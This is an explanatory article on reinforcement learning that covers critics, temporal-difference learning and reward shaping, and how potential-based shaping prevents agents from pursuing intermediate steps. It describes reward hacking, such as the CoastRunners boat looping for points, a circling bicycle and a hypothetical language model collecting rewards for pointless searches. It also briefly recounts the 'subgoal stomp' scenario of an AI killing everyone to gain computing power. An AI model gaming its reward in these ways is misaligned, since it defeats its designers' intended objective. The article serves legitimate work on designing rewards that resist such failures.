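# How reward shaping and learned values can give an agent unintended goals

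## What reward, value and goal mean in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to what happens, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that later attempts score higher. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models. Success is often rare, which leaves the program with almost nothing to learn from. Designers commonly address this by adding points for progress, such as getting nearer to a destination, or by training a second component to predict how many points are still to come from any situation and using its predictions to guide the program. Both methods can give high numbers to intermediate steps that matter only because of what they lead to. The program sometimes pursues those steps and neglects the outcome they were supposed to lead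 to.

### States, rewards and values

The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state* (for a chess program, the position on the board). The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its *policy*. The *reward function* gives the agent a number at each step, and the purpose of training is to make the sum of these numbers large.

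The sum usually comes with a weighting. In the standard set-up, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out at textbook length, training maximises the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the next step, r₁ the reward on the step after, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. It keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The designer chooses γ, and this choice affects the trained agent's behaviour, just as the reward function does.

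The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. It depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one. Unlike reward, which concerns a single step, value covers all the steps that follow. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, so the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows.

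In most tasks nobody can calculate values exactly, so the agent learns to estimate them. The component that produces the estimates is called the *critic*, or learned value function.

### How a critic learns: the corridor

For example, an agent might move along a corridor of three cells, with an exit at one end and a dead end at the other. Entering either one ends the episode. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The cells are called far, middle and near, by their distance from the exit, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

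The usual way to train the critic is *temporal-difference learning*. The agent takes one step, from state s to state s′, and receives reward r. The training procedure then changes the critic's estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, made after the agent has taken one step and observed the reward r and the next state s′. The term in brackets is the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the step size η sets how much of that difference is added to V(s). If the step went better than the critic predicted, V(s) goes up.

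Suppose the critic starts at zero everywhere, η is 1, and the agent walks from the far cell to the exit in every episode.

| After episode | Far cell | Middle cell | Near cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the first two steps change no estimates, because each gives no reward and leads from one cell with an estimate of 0 to another. The last step gives a reward of 1, so the near cell's estimate becomes 1. In the second episode, the step from the middle cell to the near cell still gives no reward, but the near cell's estimate is now 1, so the middle cell's estimate becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode, the far cell's estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After that nothing changes, because each estimate already equals the reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the next state's estimate. Murphy gets the same three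 numbers in the same order from Q-learning, a closely related method that scores each pair of a state and an action, even though the agent there wanders back and forth before it first finds the way out. A smaller η gives the same result more slowly. With η = 0.5, the near cell's estimate goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

The agent gets no reward for standing in these cells, yet the critic assigns them values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Conversely, entering the exit gives a reward of 1, but being there has a value of 0 because nothing comes after it. Reward and value can therefore differ completely for the same place, and both can be correct.

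A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives cells closer to the reward higher values. With γ = 1, the critic's values for all three cells would become 1, so an agent in the middle cell could not use them to choose which way to walk. With γ = 0, only the cell nearest the reward would have a nonzero value.

The middle cell got its 0.9 from the near cell's score, and no reward was involved in that step. Learning an estimate from another estimate is called *bootstrapping*, and it makes the method fast. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode is over and uses the return that the agent actually collected. This avoids relying on the critic's own estimates, but returns vary a lot between episodes, so learning needs many of them. When the critic is a table with one entry per state, temporal-difference learning converges to the true values under fairly mild conditions. Large agents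 use neural networks instead, and Murphy explains that the guarantee then no longer holds and the estimates can even diverge. A network also has no separate entry for each state, so adjusting it for one state shifts its output for others, including states that the agent has never visited. This lets a network handle a world with too many states for a table, but it also leads the critic to give confident scores that have never been checked against experience.

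### What the agent does with the critic

The critic's older job is to train the policy. In an *actor-critic* method the policy is the actor, and the training procedure judges each action by its estimated *advantage*:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the same quantity as the bracket in the critic's update. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the corridor after two episodes, the far cell still scores 0 and the middle cell scores 0.9. A step from far to middle earns no reward, but its advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, so the policy learns to take that step. Once the critic has settled, a step forward from the middle cell has advantage 0 because it went exactly as predicted, and a step back has advantage 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17. The agent therefore gets useful feedback on every step, long before any reward arrives.

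The critic can also score plans. A *planner* compares possible courses of action and picks the one that scores best. It needs some model of what each action would lead to, and it can rarely look ahead to the end of the task. So it looks n steps ahead, adds up the rewards it foresees, and lets the critic stand in for the rest:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(state where the plan stops)

When the planner looks two steps ahead from the far cell, the plan "forward, forward" ends in the near cell and scores 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The plan "forward, back" returns to the far cell and scores 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. The planner correctly picks the first. Neither plan includes any reward, so both scores come entirely from the critic.

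If the critic only trains the policy, engineers can discard it after training, and its mistakes then affect the agent only through what the policy learned from them. But a planner that uses the critic does so at every decision, so a mistake can change the agent's next action.

### Objective, reward function and critic

Suppose the corridor is in a real building, and the agent is a robot that should leave when the fire alarm sounds. The designer's *intended objective* is for the robot to be outside, and this objective exists in the designer's head and perhaps in a specification. The reward function is narrower. For example, it might give a reward of 1 when something breaks the beam of a sensor in the doorway. The critic is narrower still, because it only predicts how soon that reward will come.

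Each of these can fail to match the one before it. If the robot can break the beam by sticking an arm through the doorway, the reward function doesn't capture the intended objective. A robot that keeps waving its arm there is *reward hacking*, earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The critic may still be accurate, since waving does earn reward. In another case, the sensor may work while the critic overestimates the value of some corner of the building. An engineer who finds the robot in the wrong place has to know which mismatch put it there, because improving the critic won't fix a bad sensor.

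Talk of an agent's goals adds another distinction. A *terminal goal* is something pursued for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something pursued because it leads to something else. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry, gives the example of a student who studies only to qualify for a profession: the job is the end, and good grades are an instrument. (The entry uses "value" to mean a goal. In reinforcement learning a value is a number, and a state can have a high one without being anybody's goal.)

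An instrumental goal ought to depend on its connection to the end it serves. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length treatment of how to design an AI's goals, describes a goal system in which desirability passes from outcomes to the events expected to cause them. If A is desirable and the agent expects B to lead to A, then B inherits desirability from A for as long as A stays desirable and the expectation holds. In one example, an event has an 83 per cent chance of bringing about an outcome worth 14.81, so the event is worth 12.29. When the outcome's value drops to 10.06, the event's value drops to 8.35. Instrumental goals are a kind of shortcut in this scheme, because an agent with enough computing power could do without them and judge each action directly by how far it serves the end.

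A well-trained critic does much the same thing with reward. It correctly gives the near cell a score of 1 because the exit is one step away. A critic that scored the cell 0 because standing there gives no reward would be useless. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not follow every line of play to a win or a loss, so it judged positions partly by counting pieces. Pieces have no worth of their own in chess, but counting them is sensible because the player with more pieces usually wins.

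So a critic's high rating of a means can be accurate, and is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. Behaviour in ordinary conditions does not settle the matter either, because an agent that heads for the near cell in order to leave takes the same path as one that values the cell for its own sake. The two behave differently only when the near cell stops leading out, or when staying there competes with leaving. Researchers dispute whether a critic contains goals at all, but the difference in behaviour is real whether or not it is called a difference in goals.

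### Three routes from stepping stone to goal

**Conflation of reward and value.** The designer sees that good things follow from a state and rewards the agent for reaching it. Suppose that, to speed up learning, the designer gives a reward of 1 for every entry into the near cell, the same value the critic assigned to that cell. An agent in the near cell can now leave and collect 1, or it can repeatedly step back to the middle cell and forward again, collecting 1 each time it returns. With no time limit, the return from going back and forth is 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, so leaving is now a mistake under the reward function. Any bonus above roughly 0.21 makes the loop's return higher than the exit's. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns reward for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. In a case that did happen, a simulated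 bicycle rode in circles. In all of these cases, the critic can be accurate and the planner faultless. The designer has turned a means into an end by rewarding it, and more training only makes the agent better at pursuing it.

In a **critic error**, the reward function is right, but the critic overrates a state and the planner steers the agent towards it. Suppose there is a storeroom off the middle cell. Its door locks behind the agent, and the episode ends one step later with no reward, so the storeroom's true value is 0. But it has a door in its far wall, much like the near cell, and a neural network that has never trained on it scores it at 1.3. From the middle cell, a planner looking one step ahead scores the near cell at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the storeroom at 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so it sends the agent into the storeroom. The agent is then pursuing a feature that used to indicate that the exit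 was close.

Comparing many options makes this more likely. If a hundred options are equally good and each score has a random error, the planner, which picks the highest score, will almost certainly pick an option that the critic has overrated, even if the critic is right on average. Further learning can correct the mistake. If the agent survives the storeroom and the critic keeps learning with η = 0.5, a single visit cuts the estimate from 1.3 to 0.65. The planner then scores the storeroom at 0.59 and chooses the near cell again. Critic error is worst where the first visit already does too much harm, or where the critic has stopped learning.

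**Stale value.** The critic's scores were correct at first. Then builders brick up the exit and open a new one at the other end of the corridor, where the dead end used to be. The far cell should now score 1 and the near cell 0.81, but the critic still has them the other way round, so the agent heads for a blank wall. Correction can be slow even when learning continues. An agent that walks into the wall stays in the near cell, so the fresh estimate for that cell is 0.9 times the old one. Even with η = 1, a failed attempt lowers the score by only a tenth. If the engineers froze the critic before deploying the agent, the score never falls, and the agent keeps returning to the bricked-up exit.

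Value estimates can become inaccurate even if the environment stays the same. Values depend on the policy, so each improvement to the policy makes the critic's estimates slightly out of date. Murphy therefore recommends letting the critic learn faster than the policy.

A stale value and a critic error look the same when the planner makes a decision, because both give it a score that is too high. They have different causes, so preventing them takes different measures. A stale value is based on plenty of experience, all of it from before the change, so the agent needs to keep learning and detect when conditions shift. The storeroom's score was too high because the critic had no experience of the storeroom. Preventing that error would have taken training data from the places a planner is likely to pick, or less reliance on scores for places missing from the critic's training data. None of these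 measures fixes conflation, because the fault there is in the reward function.

### The older name: "subgoal stomp"

The worry that means can displace ends is older than the agents described here. Yudkowsky (2000) complained in a September mailing-list reply, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, that people discussing superintelligence failed to distinguish "supergoals" (terminal goals) from "subgoals" (instrumental ones). Nine months later, *Creating Friendly AI* named one resulting failure *subgoal stomp*. In its example, an AI is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. To get more computing power, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. In this original sense of the term, work on a subgoal destroys the supergoal it was supposed to serve. Yudkowsky offered two main explanations. The AI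 may fail to look far enough ahead to see the damage, or its designers may have taken something they saw only as a subgoal and made it the AI's supergoal, losing the context that determined when to stop. The second explanation is very close to the conflation of reward and value.

The term's meaning later changed. The AI Alignment Forum's *Subgoal stomp*, another wiki entry, credits Yudkowsky but defines it as the *replacement* of a supergoal by a subgoal, and equates it with "goal displacement". The entry's examples fit the routes above fairly well. If a manager pays engineers a bonus for finding and fixing bugs, they may collaborate to produce easy bugs, which is conflation. A person who sets out to get rich to live better, and after years of work cares only about the money, looks more like a case of a stale value. Critic error has no clear counterpart in the entry, perhaps because both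 definitions assume an agent with an explicit list of goals, and a planner can exploit a bad estimate without one.

The remedy also depends on that supposition. Yudkowsky mentioned "out-of-date subgoals" in passing and thought an AI could easily defeat them by checking whether the subgoal still leads to the supergoal. An agent can do that if it has recorded why it wanted the subgoal. The critic in the corridor has recorded a value of 0.9 for the middle cell, but it has no record connecting that value to the exit.

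## Rewarding progress, and what goes wrong

The designer of a reward function must first decide whether to reward anything besides success. Rewarding only success keeps the reward function close to the intended objective, but it can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until it succeeds, every reward is 0. If the critic's value estimates also started at 0, every advantage r + γV(s′) − V(s) is 0 as well, so training changes nothing.

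Now suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 as soon as it makes each correct choice. A random guess at the first choice is right one time in four, so the agent soon gets it right and can start on the second. If it keeps what it has learned, it needs about four attempts per choice, or 80 in all. Engineers call this kind of extra reward a *shaping reward*.

Real tasks are seldom this hard, because many routes usually lead to success. Learning still takes a lot of experience. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) cites OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2 and got through 180 years' worth of play for each day of training. Nobody can run a physical robot at that speed, so a robot's designer has even more reason to reward progress.

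### Shaping in animals and in programs

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *How to Teach Animals* that a trainer can shape behaviour almost as a sculptor shapes clay. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* credits that article with the first use of the term, though earlier authors had described the procedure.

In Skinner's method for teaching a dog to touch a cupboard handle, the trainer first makes a noise, such as the click of a toy cricket, and follows it with food until the noise works as a reward by itself. The trainer then clicks for any movement. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer clicks only for a turn towards the cupboard, then only for a step nearer, then only for a movement that brings the nose close to the handle. According to Skinner, even a beginner usually needs no more than five minutes.

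At each stage, the trainer stops rewarding the behavior that earned the dog its previous click. In *Shaping*, a set of university lecture slides, Parr (2024) includes this gradual change in the psychologist's version of the method, but doubts that it's practical to keep adjusting a robot's reward function by hand. Designers of learning agents therefore tend to write all the bonuses into the reward function at the start and leave them there, so an agent keeps earning the bonus for the first small step long after it has mastered that step.

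Animals also get full, so Skinner's dog keeps touching the handle only while it is hungry, whereas a program can collect the same reward forever. Even a live trainer can reward the wrong thing. Skinner describes a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. As she gets used to each new level of noise, she responds only to something louder, and so unintentionally trains the child to be annoying.

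### The advice against rewarding subgoals

In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) advise designers not to reward subgoals. They write in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They would reward a chess program only for winning, because if it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might find a way to take them even at the cost of losing the game.

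The designer can still make use of what they know about chess. Sutton and Barto suggest putting such knowledge into the policy or the value estimates that the agent starts with. Deep Blue's piece-counting was knowledge of this sort, since it helped the computer judge positions without changing the object of the game. If the designer is wrong and starts the critic with too high an estimate for some state, visits to that state will bring the estimate down. Experience doesn't correct a misplaced bonus in the reward function, because the critic learns to predict reward, and more experience only makes it better at predicting the bonus.

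The advice is harder to apply than it looks, because the same reward can be an end in one task and a means in another. In one of Sutton and Barto's own examples, a robot learning to walk earns reward at every time step in proportion to its forward motion. Forward motion is the objective if the designer wants a robot that walks forwards, but only a means if the robot has to reach a particular door.

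Rewarding only success can also leave out something the designer cares about. Sutton and Barto set an exercise in which a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot never improves at escaping, probably because it gets a total of 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. A common remedy, which they also mention, is to give the robot a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes.

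Step penalties are risky too, because they favour any quick ending, including failure. In the corridor from the earlier example, with γ = 0.9, suppose every step carries a penalty of 1 and the exit still gives a reward of 1, which cancels the penalty for the final step. From the far cell, walking to the exit is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.9. Stepping into the dead end ends the episode with a reward of −1, so the agent does better by giving up at once.

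### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding closer to the goal but did not penalise it for riding farther away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted by Behboudian and colleagues). The bicycle moved closer to the goal for about half of each lap and farther away for the other half, so the agent gained reward on every lap.

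In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20 by 20 grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. One version of the agent got a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, to guide it toward the goal. With γ set to 0.99, moving right and left forever earns a discounted return of about 50, while walking to the goal earns roughly 33, even with a further reward of 1 on arrival. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, this agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it was learning to cycle instead. A better learning algorithm would have found the cycle sooner, since the reward function favors it.

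The same researchers tried the idea on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the simple bonus did much less damage. The agent earned the bonus by pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. A cycle of leaning and correcting keeps the pole up, which is the objective. But the bonus still changed which behaviour was best. An agent that holds the pole perfectly upright has no lean to correct, so it earns no bonus and does worse under the altered reward function than one that lets the pole wobble.

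OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand that they are supposed to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

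DeepMind (2020) later described this as a case in which a shaping reward for hitting the targets changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, the research team had used the game's own score as a *proxy reward*, meaning one used in training although it differs from the intended objective, rather than adding a bonus to a sound reward function. The difference matters when looking for the fault, because a designer who removes every bonus they added can still inherit one from the environment. In both accounts, the agent could collect an intermediate reward repeatedly without ever finishing.

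### Looking for loops that pay

A small example shows when such a loop beats success. An agent stands on a line, five steps from a goal. Each step nearer gives a reward of 1, and a step away costs nothing. Reaching the goal gives a further 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, going straight there is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ × (1 + 10) ≈ 14.5

If the agent steps away and back forever, it earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

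0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7

With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth only 4.7 and the direct route 10.7, so the agent goes to the goal. Only the weight on later rewards has changed. The goal can add at most 10 to the return, but the value of an endless stream of small rewards keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so giving later rewards more weight makes this agent behave worse.

A comparison made only from the starting point can miss the problem:

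| γ | Loop | Straight to the goal, from five steps away | Finishing, from one step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 11 |
| 0.96 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 14.5 | 11 |

At γ = 0.96, the direct route from the start is worth more than repeatedly stepping away and back, and a designer might stop checking there. But the agent can choose again at every step. Once it is next to the goal, finishing is worth 11 and the loop is worth 12.2, so the agent walks four steps towards the goal, as intended, and then moves back and forth beside it forever. This happens when γ is above about 0.956.

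A time limit changes how the agent fails. With 25 steps and no discounting, the agent earns the most reward by taking 15 steps toward the goal and 10 away from it, arriving on the last step. This earns 25, while going straight to the goal earns 15. An engineer who checked only whether the agent arrived would miss the extra steps.

A designer can check before training whether the rewards favor going in circles over completing the task. If a loop of n steps returns the agent to the state where it began, and the discounted rewards along the way add up to C, then repeating the loop forever is worth C / (1 − γⁿ), where γ is the discount factor. If this is more than the agent can get from that state by completing the task, the agent has a reason never to complete it. The designer has to make this comparison for every state on the way to the goal.

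Parr's slides give the stricter condition that, in tasks without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop should add up to zero. In the example, a penalty of 1 for each step away would achieve this. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack a general form of this property, known as potential-based shaping.

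Nobody can list every loop in a large environment, but a designer can check whether the agent can earn each bonus more than once, and what it must give up to get back into position. The boat's targets reappeared by themselves, and the football-playing agent can let go of the ball and touch it again. The same problem would arise with a language model that earned 0.1 for each correctly formatted call to a search tool and 1 for a right answer. With no discounting and no limit on calls, ten pointless searches would earn as much as a right answer.

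Checking for loops doesn't catch the problem in Sutton and Barto's chess example, because a captured piece stays captured. The opponent has 15 pieces that the program can take, and at 0.1 each they add up to 1.5, more than the 1 it gets for a win. The designer therefore also has to add up the one-off bonuses that an agent could collect before failing. Shrinking them helps, but Parr calls the balancing tricky, and a bonus that is too small won't speed up learning much.

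Checking a reward function on paper won't catch every loop, so it makes sense to record success separately from reward during training. OpenAI's boat had an excellent score but didn't finish the race. If reward rises while the success rate falls, that is a strong sign that the agent has found a way to earn reward without completing the task.

### The case for rewarding means

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto have defended rewarding the means to a goal, although Barto co-wrote the textbook that advises against it. They argue that an agent with limited learning or foresight may serve the designer's objective best when its reward function differs from that objective. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a dissertation that Singh and Lewis supervised, is about designing effective rewards for such "bounded" agents.

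The argument separates two jobs that a reward function usually does at once. One is to record what the designer wants, and the other is to drive the agent's learning and choices. For an agent that could learn everything and plan to the end of time, the same function can do both. For any weaker agent, the function that drives it is a design setting like any other, and the designer should choose it by results:

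best reward function = the R for which an agent driven by R achieves most of the intended objective

The intended objective still determines which R is best, but the definition doesn't require R to equal that objective. A function that rewards means to the objective will be a better R than the objective itself whenever it makes up for something the agent can't do.

For example, suppose the agent on the line has no critic. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the rewards it foresees, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. The discount factor is 0.99.

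| Steps the planner looks ahead | Reward of 10 at the goal only | With 1 added for each step nearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No guidance at the start | Goes straight to the goal |
| 3 | No guidance at the start | Never finishes |
| 5 | Goes straight to the goal | Never finishes |

When only the goal is rewarded, no reward is within two steps of the start, so all the two-step planner's plans score 0 and it can do no better than wander. With the bonus, plans that move toward the goal score higher, so it heads that way. Once it is next to the goal, finishing scores 11 and stepping away and back scores 0.99, so it finishes. The reward function still rewards repeating that loop, but this planner doesn't look far enough ahead for looping to score more than finishing. The reward function with the bonus is clearly better at getting this agent to the goal.

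This agent has no critic, so it can't use Sutton and Barto's alternative of putting the knowledge into the starting value estimates. A designer could add a critic, or build a planner that looks five steps ahead. But both take computing power or training time, and however much of these the designer uses, an agent in a complicated world will sometimes be unable to look far enough ahead. Rewarding progress also helps when learning is limited. In the task with 20 choices, an agent that gets only a thousand attempts will almost certainly fail if only success earns reward, but is quite likely to succeed if each correct choice does.

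This is a good argument, and it shows that "reward only what you want" can't be right for every agent. But its conclusion applies to a particular agent with particular limits, and the third column of the table shows what can happen when those limits change. Next to the goal, a planner that looks three steps ahead can compare finishing now, for 11, with a plan to step away, step back and then finish:

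0 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 11 ≈ 11.8

The second plan scores higher, so the agent steps away. It then steps back, makes the same comparison and steps away again. It never reaches the goal, even though every plan it makes beside the goal ends with reaching it. With the same reward function and environment, an agent that looks one step less far ahead reaches the goal reliably.

When an agent becomes more capable, its designer needs to check the reward function again, even if the old version worked well for years. The agent might have a deeper planner, a larger discount factor γ, or more training, which gives it time to find a reward loop it had missed. Past good behaviour is weak evidence that the reward function is safe, since the weaker agent behaved well partly because it couldn't exploit the reward. The designer also needs to measure the intended objective separately from the reward, because otherwise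 nobody can tell whether a bonus is still helping.

The bonus can also be temporary. Behboudian and colleagues keep the advice out of the agent's main value estimates and use it to bias which actions the agent chooses. This bias is strong at the start of training and gradually shrinks to zero. This is closer to what Skinner's trainer does, since the help goes away once the learner can manage without it.

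## Shaping rewards that keep the best policy the same

A bonus for progress goes wrong when the agent can undo its progress at no cost and then earn the bonus again. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper describes a way to charge the agent for going back. The designer gives each state s a fixed score Φ(s), called its *potential*. On every step from s to s′, the agent gets this shaping reward on top of its ordinary reward:

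F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward at each step is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The potential can be any score of states, such as minus the distance to a goal, the number of keys collected or the height of a robot's body. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are best, even if the designer chose the potential badly.

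### Why the shaping reward cancels

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later term except the last, and after n steps all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

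If the agent goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the first term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to 0 as n grows. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the term is 0 too. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

The gaps between policies also stay the same. Under any policy, shaping changes a state's value from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), so a policy that was 0.3 short of the best one is still 0.3 short. Without discounting, γⁿ stays at 1 and no longer shrinks the potential of the last state, so Ng and colleagues require every policy to eventually reach a final state with potential 0.

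The agent in the last section started five steps from a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.99. With a plain bonus of 1 for each step nearer, stepping away and back forever had a discounted return of 49.7, compared with 14.5 for going to the goal. We can instead define the potential as minus the distance to the goal, on a line or an open grid.

| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| From distance 5 to 4 | −3.96 + 5 = 1.04 |
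| From 4 to 3 | −2.97 + 4 = 1.03 |
| From 3 to 2 | −1.98 + 3 = 1.02 |
| From 2 to 1 | −0.99 + 2 = 1.01 |
| From 1 to the goal | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Back from 4 to 5 | −4.95 + 4 = −0.95 |

The discounted shaping rewards for the five steps to the goal add up to exactly 5. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns 1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0995 on each lap, for a discounted total of 0.0995 / (1 − 0.99²), which is also exactly 5. Standing still earns 0.05 per step, which also totals 5 after discounting. Only the goal's own reward makes a difference, adding 0.99⁴ × 10, or about 9.6, so reaching the goal is worth about 14.6, compared with 5 for looping or standing still.

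Each lap still has a small positive reward. Looping gains the agent nothing overall, because going to the goal collects the same 5, but a learner that has seen only a few steps hasn't learned that.

The potential also helps the planner that stopped finishing once it could look three steps ahead. Over n steps, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so a planner with no critic chooses as if Φ were its critic. Next to the goal, finishing scores 11, while stepping away, stepping back and then finishing scores 1 + 0.99² × 10, or about 10.8. The planner now goes straight to the goal and finishes, whether it looks two, three or five steps ahead.

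### Are all other bonuses unsafe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a bonus doesn't have the potential form, someone can construct an environment and an ordinary reward for which adding the bonus changes the best policy. The same bonus may leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own environment, and Ng and colleagues limit the claim in their abstract with the words "unless further assumptions are made". In the three-cell corridor, for example, a bonus of 0.1 for entering the near cell is not potential-based, yet leaving by the exit is still best, because looping becomes better only when the bonus exceeds about 0.21. A designer who knows the environment well enough to calculate that threshold can use the plain bonus. The potential form is useful when the designer doesn't know the environment that well, because the proof that it preserves the best policy doesn't require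 knowing where actions lead.

Reward functions written by language models usually don't have the form that guarantees the best policy stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes generated rewards that leave out the discount factor and sometimes include penalties for stagnation, so it claims no such guarantee for them. It adds that a milestone bonus given only once can't accumulate, but can still change which route the agent prefers.

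### The ideal potential

The best potential is the optimal value V*, meaning the value of each state under the best policy. The agent's total reward for a step is then

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

On average this equals the *optimal advantage* of the action, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other action. From the middle cell of the corridor, stepping forward gives 0 and stepping back gives −0.17, the same advantages the trained critic gave. An agent that considered only the next reward would now choose optimal actions.

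Using the values themselves as rewards can change the best policy. If the agent received a cell's value as reward each time it entered, 1 for the near cell and 0.9 for the middle one, moving back and forth between them would be worth about 9.5, compared with 1 for leaving.

In practice the potential is a guess at V*, since a designer who knew V* wouldn't need to train anything. In the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Every step gave a reward of −1. Ng and colleagues reasoned that each attempted move would bring the agent about 0.8 of a step closer to the goal, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential.

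In another version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole route takes about t steps and the agent has completed n of the five stages, the potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, so the agent is rewarded for reaching subgoals. Sutton and Barto advise against such rewards, but here they don't change the best policy. The state has to record which flags the agent has collected, because the potential must depend only on the state.

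### The end of an episode

The cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ), the discounted potential of the last state. If that isn't 0, the shaping gives the agent an incentive, separate from the ordinary reward, to end the episode in some states rather than others.

Suppose a goal that gives a reward of 1 is five steps straight ahead of an agent, and a pit is four steps ahead on the same line. The safe route around the pit takes 30 steps. The potential is 10 minus the straight-line distance to the goal, so it is 5 at the start, 9 at the pit and 10 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, falling into the pit gives a total discounted reward, including shaping, of 0.99⁴ × 9 − 5, or about 3.65. Reaching the goal gives 0.99³⁰ × 10 + 0.99²⁹ − 5, or about 3.14, so the agent does better by jumping into the pit.

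Marek Grześ solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to 0 at the last step of every episode, however it ends (recounted in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024). Both routes then receive −5 in shaping reward, so the route to the goal comes out ahead by the goal's own reward of 0.75.

The fix has an awkward side effect when potentials are negative, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from a negative potential to 0 gives a positive reward, even if the agent has just died. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculated this for a small grid with a strip of lava. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava gives about 0.5 of shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping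 rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But agents haven't learned this early in training, and with this potential they died in the lava more than twice as often during that period.

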